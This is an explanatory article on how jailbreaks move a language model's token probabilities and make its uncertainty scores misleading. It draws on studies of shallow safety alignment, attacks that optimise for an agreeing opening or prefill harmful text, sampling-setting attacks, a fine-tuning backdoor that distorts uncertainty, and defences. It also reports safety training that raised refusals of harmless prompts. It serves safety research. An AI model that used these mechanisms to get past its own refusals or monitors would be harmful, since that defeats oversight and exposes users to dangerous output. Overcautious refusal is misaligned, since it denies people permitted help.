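# How jailbreaks change a language model's token probabilities and make its confidence scores misleading

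## Token probabilities, uncertainty scores and the claim about jailbreaks

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to what could come next. Researchers in uncertainty quantification use these probabilities to estimate how far a reader can trust an answer. They reason that an answer is probably a guess if the model spread its probability over many continuations instead of putting nearly all of it on one.

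A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. To do this, it has to change the model's token probabilities, which are also used to estimate how far its answers can be trusted. Some experiments have found that a model's uncertainty rises during a jailbreak, while others have found that it falls. Whether people can still rely on the estimates depends on which score they use and how they interpret it.

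### How a model arrives at a token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe the process, the last layers of the network turn the text so far into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The network first computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax then converts the scores:

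p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σᵥ exp(z(v))

Here z(w) is the score of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution, which is the probability the model assigns to each token coming next, given the text so far. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the probabilities add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Because of the exponential, modest changes in score have large effects. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

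The software around the model then picks a token. It takes the most probable one, or it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. Every distribution therefore depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as the product of the steps:

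P(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

### Scores that use the token probabilities

Write pₜ for the probability that the model gave to the token it actually produced at step t. The surprisal of that token is −log pₜ. It is zero when the model was certain of the token and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Adding up the surprisals of all the tokens gives the negative logarithm of the product above, so a long answer gets a bad total merely by being long. Shorinwa and colleagues note that token-based methods do poorly on long answers for this reason, and the usual remedy is to average over the L tokens of the answer:

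Mean surprisal = −(1/L) Σₜ log pₜ

Perplexity = exp(mean surprisal)

Both depend only on the tokens that the model produced. Entropy takes in the alternatives as well. It is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, and it is low when one token holds nearly all the probability:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v), with p the next-token distribution at step t

Maximum token entropy = maxₜ Hₜ

In an invented example, someone asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the model correctly answers "It opened in 1932". To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that each word is one token and that only two or three tokens have nonzero probability at each step. All logarithms are natural.

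| Token written | Its probability | Other candidates | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.80 | The (0.20) | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| opened | 0.90 | was (0.10) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| in | 0.99 | on (0.01) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1932 | 0.60 | 1930 (0.30), 1923 (0.10) | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The surprisals add up to 0.85, so the mean surprisal is 0.21 and the perplexity is 1.24, which means the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 1.24 equally likely tokens. The maximum token entropy is 0.90, at the year. The maximum is useful because the other three words are grammatical and had little uncertainty, so averaging over all four dilutes the uncertainty about the one word that carries the information.

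Suppose the same model had learned the wrong year and gave "1923" a probability of 0.95, with the other three steps unchanged. The mean surprisal drops to 0.10, the perplexity to 1.10 and the maximum token entropy to 0.50, so the false answer looks more certain than the true one on every score.

The literature uses "confidence" and "uncertainty" loosely, but the difference matters when someone is attacking the model. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty as a property of the model's whole range of possible outputs for a question, and confidence as a property of one particular output. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, while the probability of an answer is a measure of confidence. A model can be uncertain over its outputs in general and still attach high confidence to a specific one.

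### Scores that need only the text

A user who cannot see the probabilities can put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers. Vashurin and colleagues describe a family of methods that collect K answers, compute a similarity s for every pair and condense the results into one number. The plainest way to condense them is the average:

Agreement = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ s(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

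One choice for s is the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either answer. Another is the probability, according to a separate model, that one answer implies the other. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of a question about where Buckingham Palace is. A model can phrase the correct answer in many ways, and a measure that counts words scores the different phrasings as disagreement.

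Semantic entropy deals with this by sorting the sampled answers into clusters that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the clusters:

Semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c), over all clusters c

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of samples in cluster c. If seven out of ten answers give 1932 in various wordings and three give 1930, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten give 1932, it is zero, even if the wordings differ. Another version, which requires access to the probabilities, weights each sample by its sequence probability.

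Verbalised confidence takes the least work to obtain. The user asks the model, in the original prompt or in a follow-up, how sure it is, and treats an answer of 90%, for example, as a probability of 0.9. The model generates "90" in the same way as any other token, so the figure is not calculated from the next-token distribution of the answer. Shorinwa and colleagues report that these figures are mostly between 80% and 100% and are often multiples of five. The evidence conflicts on whether they are any better than token probabilities. The same survey cites one study in which verbalised figures were better calibrated and another in which token-based scores generally did better.

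### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the rate of success. Among all the answers to which a perfectly calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct. In symbols, with Ŷ the model's answer, Y the right one and P̂ the confidence:

P(Y = Ŷ | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average departure from this ideal. One sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and weights each gap by the share of answers in the bin:

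ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 24 right, which is 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Even with that respectable result, the confidence score is almost useless for picking out the wrong answers, because 15 of the 31 errors are in the high-confidence group. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation; the example's is 0.58. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.69 would have an ECE of zero, because 69 of them are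 right, but an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates any other two groups, including jailbreak prompts and ordinary ones.

Perplexity and entropy are not limited to values between 0 and 1, so computing an ECE from them requires a conversion. Vashurin and colleagues sort answers to a held-out set of questions into bins by uncertainty and use the average quality in each bin as the confidence. This conversion depends on the held-out questions, which may not resemble a jailbreak prompt.

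### What people do with the scores, and who can compute them

Researchers are interested in these scores largely because of hallucinations, which are plausible but factually wrong text. Vashurin and colleagues argue that a system can abstain when its uncertainty passes a threshold and hand the input to a human operator, which matters most in areas such as healthcare, where errors have serious consequences. Liu and colleagues describe a clinical version in which the model flags uncertain diagnoses for a specialist. In robotics, Shorinwa and colleagues describe a planner called KnowNo that uses the token probability of each possible next action and requests human help if more than one action remains plausible.

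More recent systems act on the score while the model is still writing. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that switch on longer reasoning when entropy is high at the start of a line of code, send a model back to an earlier step when its uncertainty rises, or decide whether an agent should call a search tool. A misleading score in such a system changes what the software does, even if no one sees the score.

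Perplexity, entropy and other token-level uncertainty scores require token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can read the full distribution at every step. Customers of a hosted model get only what the provider chooses to return, and OpenAI now returns little. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for log probabilities, according to its *Changelog* (2026). For the rest of the family, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove the log-probability parameters from any request that leaves reasoning on. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra. This implies that they can get token probabilities only from the first three models, and only for answers written without reasoning first.

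The restriction is older than GPT-6. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor dates it to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. Developers still want log probabilities. In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user wanted them as a lightweight confidence signal for classification labels but found the field empty whenever the model had to answer in a fixed format. Such users can use repeated sampling and verbalised confidence instead. Shorinwa and colleagues expect white-box methods, which need access to a model's internals, to become harder to apply as more developers close their models. They name OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as models without complete access.

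### Predictable, true and safe

A token-level score measures how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it. In all these uses, people take the score as evidence that the claim in the text is true, and sometimes that the answer is safe to show to a user. Predictability, truth and safety are separate, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

More predictable answers tend to be true more often, which makes the scores useful, but training data can make a false answer the most predictable one, as with the wrong year for the bridge. Sampling the model repeatedly does not fix this. When Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4 what happened to Google in June 2007, it replied that the company had announced Android, which actually happened that November. It gave the same wrong answer when asked again, so any score based on agreement between answers would have been high.

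Confidence scores are an even weaker guide to safety than to accuracy. Accurate instructions for something dangerous can be as predictable as a stock refusal, and a score that rated them reliable would be perfectly calibrated even though the instructions were unsafe. Liu and colleagues define calibration relative to a "correctness function" that decides whether an answer is good, and researchers normally choose one that checks answers against a reference. A score calibrated this way does not measure harm. Anyone who uses it as a safety check can receive a false confidence signal, meaning an uncertainty score that indicates a trustworthy answer when the answer is false or harmful, even if the score works as designed.

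### The claim and its source

In a section headed "Entropy is not Factuality", Shorinwa and colleagues write that token distributions "can be manipulated in jailbreaking attacks, leading to misleading confidence estimates", and in some cases to non-factual responses. They call for research that makes token-level methods more robust to adversarial attack. The survey is broad and useful, and a reader could easily take its claim about jailbreaks as a settled finding.

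The claim about jailbreaks has a single citation, number 242 in the reference list, which is Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024). *Uncertainty is Fragile* used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that raises a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions while leaving its top answer unchanged. This is good evidence that someone with access to a model's training can corrupt its uncertainty scores, but poor evidence for the claim about jailbreaks. A jailbreak changes only the input, whereas a backdoor changes the model's parameters. The backdoor also makes the model seem too uncertain, while the worry about jailbreaks is that the model will seem too confident. And because the attack was designed to preserve the top answer, it doesn't show that a model will give non-factual responses. Shorinwa and colleagues make a similar claim earlier in the survey, again citing only Zeng and colleagues, directly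 after reporting a study in which entropy rose under jailbreak prompts.

The claim may be true even though its citation is weak, but each part needs its own evidence. The first part, that jailbreaks change token probabilities, is close to true by definition. A model that samples its tokens at random may comply once by luck, but an input that reliably turns refusals into answers must have moved probability from refusals to answers. Measurements are still needed to show how much probability moves and at which tokens. The second part, that this change makes confidence scores misleading, is a much stronger claim. The direction of the change matters here, because a threshold that flags high uncertainty can catch attacks that raise uncertainty but will miss attacks that lower it. The third part, that the answers also become less factual, needs separate evidence because a jailbroken model may produce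 something harmful and entirely correct.

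## How a jailbreak moves probability from refusal to compliance

Safety training raises the probability that a model will respond to a harmful request with a refusal. In the models researchers have measured, most of this change is in the probabilities of the first few tokens of the answer. A jailbreak that changes those tokens therefore often changes the whole answer.

### Why the opening matters so much

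The opening of an answer affects everything the model writes after it. People who write "I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions, and a model trained on their text learns this pattern. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rest of an answer depends on its opening. They gave two safety-trained models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

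They then made the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, start each answer with a refusal. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Forced opening | Harmful answers, Llama 2 base | Harmful answers, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
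| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Five words bring an untrained model close to the harmfulness rate of a safety-trained one. This gives safety training an easy shortcut, because it can make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few stock openings and leaving everything else alone. Split a harmful answer to a prompt x into its first token h₁ and the rest:

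P(harmful answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest | x, h₁)

If training pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the probability of the whole answer is also zero. The model could still complete the answer with probability 1 if something else supplied that token. Qi and colleagues call the general pattern shallow safety alignment.

### Measuring how deep safety training goes

To find out whether real models take the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every token position. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

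Dₖ = Σᵥ p_safe(v) log [p_safe(v) / p_base(v)]

Both distributions are for the token at position k, given the same prompt and the same preceding answer text. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if the safety-trained model assigns high probability to tokens that the base model gives low probability. Since safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers on their own, the researchers used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write one for each of the 330 instructions. They then computed both models' predictions at each position in those answers.

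For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Partway through a harmful answer, the two models predicted much the same continuation. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens came from the harmful text, compared with 0% when it started from scratch. Forty tokens of harmful text raised the figure only to 57.0%, so the first five account for about three quarters of the effect. Even after 40 tokens, 43% of the answers did not get the top harmfulness grade of 5. Some safety training may survive that far into an answer, or the answers may have been too poor to earn the top grade.

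The researchers attribute this shallowness to how developers train models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates answers written by people, and people don't write answers that begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards or penalises the model's own answers. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training on what to do after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that a model trained to continue text consistently tends to continue whatever it has started, and suggests that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening tokens.

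Later work supports the finding but narrows it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer in three models. Standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, still suppressed tokens at positions 20 to 100, by 3.3 on average, though less than a staged version of the same training did. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that the evidence fits selected models and settings, but objects to the stronger claim that post-training changes only a model's style. Outsiders can make the per-token comparison only on open-weight models, and the two that Qi and colleagues measured are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

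A model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes at each token, can also contain information about harm that its next-token distribution doesn't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these states at various depths in harmful answers. The states at the answer's own tokens gave little indication of harm. But when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, the states at those markers clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text, and more clearly the further the answer had gone. This suggests that the effect of safety training on the output fades after the opening, while the information that the text is harmful remains in the network. A score computed from token probabilities may not reflect that information.

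### What different jailbreaks do to the distribution

Some jailbreaks raise the probability of an agreeing opening. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, give the quantity that a well-known attack of this type minimises:

Loss = −Σₘ log p(target token m | attacked prompt, earlier target tokens)

This is the summed surprisal of the agreeing opening. A successful attack of this type lowers that surprisal by construction, and any score that averages surprisal over the answer includes the opening's tokens.

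Najmuldeen and Mousavi attacked modified Llama models that can produce their output from either an intermediate layer or the last one. On Llama 3 8B, the final loss at the last layer was a third of that at the earliest exit, and the attack success rate on one benchmark was 28% at the last layer and 4% at the earliest exit. On Llama 2 7B, the final losses were similar, and the success rates ranged from 36% to 44%. We would expect this pattern if a more probable opening makes an attack more likely to succeed. But the full models were also more capable than their early exits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the opening's probability from the effect of capability.

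Other jailbreaks lower the probability of refusal tokens without favouring any particular alternative, so the lost probability goes to the tokens that were next most likely. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* cites earlier work which found that refusal tokens often stay among the top-ranked candidates during an attack. Some defences raise their probability again while the model generates its response.

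Changing the sampling settings has a similar effect, although it isn't a jailbreak in the strict sense because the input stays the same. One such setting is temperature, a number by which the software divides every token score before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so the software picks improbable openings more often. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, an attack that varied the sampling settings succeeded on 54.9% of the instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark and 84.3% of those in MaliciousInstruct.

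A jailbreak can also move the input away from what safety training covered. The model then doesn't treat the request as one to refuse, and its token probabilities resemble those for a harmless question. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) suspect in *First Token Matters* that many jailbreaks act at this earlier stage. They trained a single artificial token that promotes safe answers and placed it just before the start of a model's output. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the token cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 37.3% to 2.2%, but it cut the success rate of a benchmark of natural-language jailbreaks only from 50.8% to 23.2%.

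If those jailbreaks worked only by changing the opening, a repair at the opening should have done better. But the evidence is not conclusive, because attacks that optimise for an agreeing opening resisted the same repair almost as well, with a drop from 62.0% to 25.3%. These attacks may have outweighed the added token without affecting the model's recognition of harm.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

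Qi and colleagues tried to fix the shallowness by training the model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Each of their 256 examples combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the model learned to refuse from the start, and in the other half it learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. These spliced answers are incoherent, so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce them. The researchers also included ordinary requests with the original model's answers, to preserve its usual behaviour elsewhere.

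The divergence from the base model at later positions rose considerably. KL divergence does not show whether a change is for better or worse, so the researchers attacked the model again. The figures below are attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of harmful text already in the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens of harmful text already in the answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
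| Optimised for an agreeing opening, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised for an agreeing opening, AdvBench benchmark | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training worked best against the attack it most resembled. It only halved the success of optimised attacks on HEx-PHI, which suggests that those attacks do more than get the model past its first few words. The training did little harm to the model's general ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. None of these benchmarks is designed to test harmless requests that look dangerous, where a model trained to refuse more readily is most likely to get worse.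 Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the paper, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

Their other remedy protects the opening of a response against later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a different threat from a jailbreak, but it is a useful test of the theory. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the distribution changed most at the first few tokens. If the safety training depends on those tokens, limiting changes to their probabilities should preserve it.

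To do this, the researchers modified the training loss so that each token's usual influence on the model is multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + exp(βₜ dₜ)), with dₜ = log p_new(yₜ) − log p_safe(yₜ)

Here p_new is the fine-tuned model's probability, p_safe is the original model's, and βₜ sets how strongly the method limits change at position t. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the training token more probable than the original did. Once the token is 2.7 times as probable, the weight is 0.24 if β is 2 and 0.95 if β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn freely after the first five tokens.

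With this loss, full fine-tuning on the harmful pairs led to a success rate of 4.6% on Llama, compared with 88.9% for standard fine-tuning. On Gemma the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Llama improved less from harmless training on school mathematics, reaching 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%, but Gemma did no worse than with the standard loss. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose such a loss on its customers, but this wouldn't protect a published model, because anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune with the ordinary loss. The experiment is probably stronger evidence for the theory than the divergence curve, because it intervenes on the opening tokens and measures the effect on safety.

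More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* built on the same preference method with staged training, which raised the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to write an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. This spreads the divergence from training over the assessment, with a peak near the decision. In the paper's tests, overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so attackers can still target the decision, even if the training also made the reply itself more resistant. The paper nonetheless presents spreading the divergence as removing the single point that attackers could target.

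### Reasoning models

In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, the first token matters less in one sense. Yang and colleagues sampled answers to harmful requests from two reasoning models derived from Llama and Qwen, and found that the opening word no longer indicated whether the model would refuse. Most answers began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal.

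Forcing the first token to be "Safety" still lowered the attack success rate, from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based one. An eight-token sentence about safety lowered it less, to 10.5% and 24.6%. A hidden-state signal associated with refusal also dropped sharply at the first generated token. The Llama-based model showed a similar drop on harmless requests, so the drop alone can't be what makes an answer unsafe.

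In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four other open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state at the first thinking token whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, so the decision was largely predictable before any visible reasoning. A classifier that saw only the text of that token did little better than chance.

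The reasoning that followed rarely changed the decision. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at a certain length, sampled eight final answers from that point and calculated 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This value is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95–5 split would give. The majority outcome was the same with reasoning on or off for 70% to 97% of prompts.

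Safety training mostly changed how often the models tested refused, and did little to improve their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. Ri and colleagues caution that they tested only open-weight models of moderate size.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a similar classifier but found that the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and then collapsed at the last tokens before the answer. This can still be compatible with the finding that the outcome is settled at the start, because a collapse that affects all prompts alike would leave their ranking, and so the AUROC, intact. The studies also used different models, so the location of the drop may vary between models. In either case, a reasoning model's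 first-token probabilities are a poor guide to whether it will refuse.

### A two-outcome example

Suppose the first token of an answer can only be "refuse" or "comply". If the model refuses with probability r, the entropy is:

H = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

The table uses natural logarithms, so the units are nats. The last column is the KL divergence of each distribution from the one without an attack.

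| | Refuse | Comply | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Partial shift | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.27 |
| Complete reversal | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 3.74 |

A partial shift raises the entropy sevenfold, but a complete reversal leaves it unchanged, because entropy depends on how concentrated the probability is, regardless of which token holds it. The divergence does reveal the reversal, but computing the divergence requires the distribution for the same request without the attack, which a monitor on a live system doesn't normally have.

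Refusal's token score starts 3.89 above compliance's. An attack that removes this lead produces the even split, and one that shifts the scores by twice as much produces the reversal, in which compliance leads by 3.89. Entropy therefore rises and then falls as the attack gets stronger. One experiment could correctly find that its jailbreaks raise entropy, and another that its jailbreaks lower it, because their attacks differ in strength.

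Real models have many ways to phrase each option, and this can overturn the result. If no token can begin both a refusal and a compliant answer, the full entropy is:

H(first token) = H(decision) + r × H(refusal wording) + (1 − r) × H(compliant wording)

Suppose the model always refuses with the same token but has four equally likely ways to start complying. Completely reversing the probabilities of refusal and compliance then raises the entropy from 0.126 to 1.457. Some asymmetry of this kind is plausible because safety-trained models favour stock refusals, but an attack that forces one specific agreeing opening would remove it.

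The reasoning model that Yang and colleagues examined shows the opposite problem. Its first-token probabilities were 0.55 for "Okay" and 0.45 for "Alright", which gives an entropy of 0.688. The even split in the table has almost the same entropy, but here the uncertainty is between two words that mean the same thing.

The example also leaves out every later token. If the software draws "comply" at a probability of 0.02, that token has a surprisal of 3.91. In a 300-token answer, it adds only 0.013 to the mean surprisal. Maximum token entropy would capture a spike at the opening only if no later token had higher entropy.

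The sampling temperature affects both the entropy and the answer. At a temperature of 2, the unattacked probabilities become 0.875 for refusal and 0.125 for compliance, which raises the entropy to 0.377. If the software always takes the most probable token, an attack can raise the probability of compliance from 0.02 to 0.49 and the model will still refuse, although the entropy has risen to 0.693. A further increase to 0.51 changes the answer to compliance but leaves the entropy the same.

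## Why a false or harmful answer can still score as certain

A jailbreak only has to get a model past its refusal. The answer that follows can get a high confidence score even if it is false or harmful, and most of the reasons for this also apply to ordinary answers.

### Later tokens inherit an early mistake

A token's probability depends on everything before it, including any mistakes. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the most populous country in 2024. The model names the United States, although the correct answer is India. Its uncertainty is still low because each token is likely given the ones before it.

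Suppose the model gives "India" a probability of 0.60 as the first token of its answer and "United" 0.30. If the software happens to draw "United", the next tokens will almost certainly be "States", "of" and "America", with probabilities of perhaps 0.999, 0.98 and 0.999.

| Answer | Probability of the whole answer | Mean surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| United States of America | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.36 |

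The wrong answer is half as probable as the right one, but it looks more certain on both averaged scores. The probabilities of its last three tokens reflect only how well those tokens fit after "United", not whether the United States is the most populous country.

The same thing happens over longer stretches of text. If the model goes on to give a population figure and a reason, it writes those tokens to fit the wrong country. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this "snowballing", in which a model elaborates on a false premise to stay coherent, without going back to check it. Each elaboration can add more low-surprisal tokens to the average.

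When a jailbroken answer opens by agreeing to the request, that opening makes a compliant continuation likely, just as "United" makes "States" likely. The later probabilities mainly reflect how well each token continues from the opening.

Shorinwa and colleagues describe a correction called trainable attention-based dependency. It uses a regression model to learn how strongly tokens depend on one another and adjusts the uncertainty accordingly. Because it learns from examples, it may work less well on jailbroken answers if they don't resemble the training data.

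### Averaging hides the decisive token

Averaging over a whole answer can hide a low probability at the token that matters. Suppose 19 of an answer's 20 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one, perhaps a dose or a date, has a probability of 0.30. The table compares this answer with three other invented ones.

| Answer | Mean surprisal | Perplexity | Maximum surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
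| 20 tokens at 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.010 | 0.01 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.070 | 1.072 | 1.20 |
| 20 tokens at 0.933 | 0.069 | 1.072 | 0.07 |
| 299 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.014 | 1.014 | 1.20 |

The answer with the doubtful token has a perplexity of only 1.07, the same as an answer in which the model gave every token a fairly high probability. The problem is worse in longer answers. In a 300-token answer, the doubtful token raises the perplexity only from 1.010 to 1.014, which no practical threshold would detect. Step-by-step instructions are often this long, and a single wrong quantity can ruin them.

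The maximum surprisal reveals the weak point, at 1.20 nats, but it raises false alarms in long answers. Tokens in good text can have high surprisal because the model could have chosen a synonym or a different sentence structure. If 2% of tokens in good text have a surprisal above 1.2 nats, and these tokens occur independently, a good 20-token answer has a 33% chance of containing at least one. For good 300-token answers the chance is 99.8%, so a threshold of 1.2 nats would flag nearly all of them.

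Other methods are designed to identify which tokens matter. Shorinwa and colleagues describe Meaning-Aware Response Scoring, which weights each token by its contribution to the meaning of the answer. If the decisive token in the 20-token example got half the total weight, the perplexity would rise from 1.07 to 1.83. Claim-conditioned probability instead splits the text into claims and scores each one from its own tokens. Both methods rely on another model to find the important parts, and neither helps if the answering model gave the wrong dose a probability of 0.99.

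### Repeated samples can agree on the same falsehood

Comparing several answers to the same question avoids the averaging problem, because a date the model is unsure of tends to vary from one answer to the next. This method misses an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and, when it was wrong, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

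In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well common methods distinguish wrong answers from right ones in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the four models and both sets of questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

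| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy falls from the best training-free method to roughly chance, largely because of how the errors are defined. If all the samples for a wrong answer mean the same thing, its semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. A correct answer can then only tie with the error or look less certain, so an AUROC computed from the same samples can't exceed 0.5. The result for token probabilities is more informative, though the definition affects it too, because a model seldom gives the same answer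 15 times unless it puts most of its probability on that answer.

A low sampling temperature also makes agreement between samples weaker evidence of certainty. Suppose an answer is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.80 and the right one 0.20. The chance of drawing the wrong token 15 times in a row is then 3.5%. At 0.5, the temperature used in this experiment, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance of drawing it 15 times in a row rises to 40%. All the samples can therefore agree on a wrong answer even when the model gives the right one a substantial probability.

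A different model often helps because it makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues don't know what causes these errors, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be responsible. If so, models trained on similar text would share some of these errors, and a second model wouldn't help detect the shared ones.

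### How often models are certain and wrong

A false answer may score as certain because the model learned the wrong fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for false answers that score as certain even though the model can answer the question correctly. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with a different introduction. The new introduction was either written in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project or was a story about two students that contained deliberate typos.

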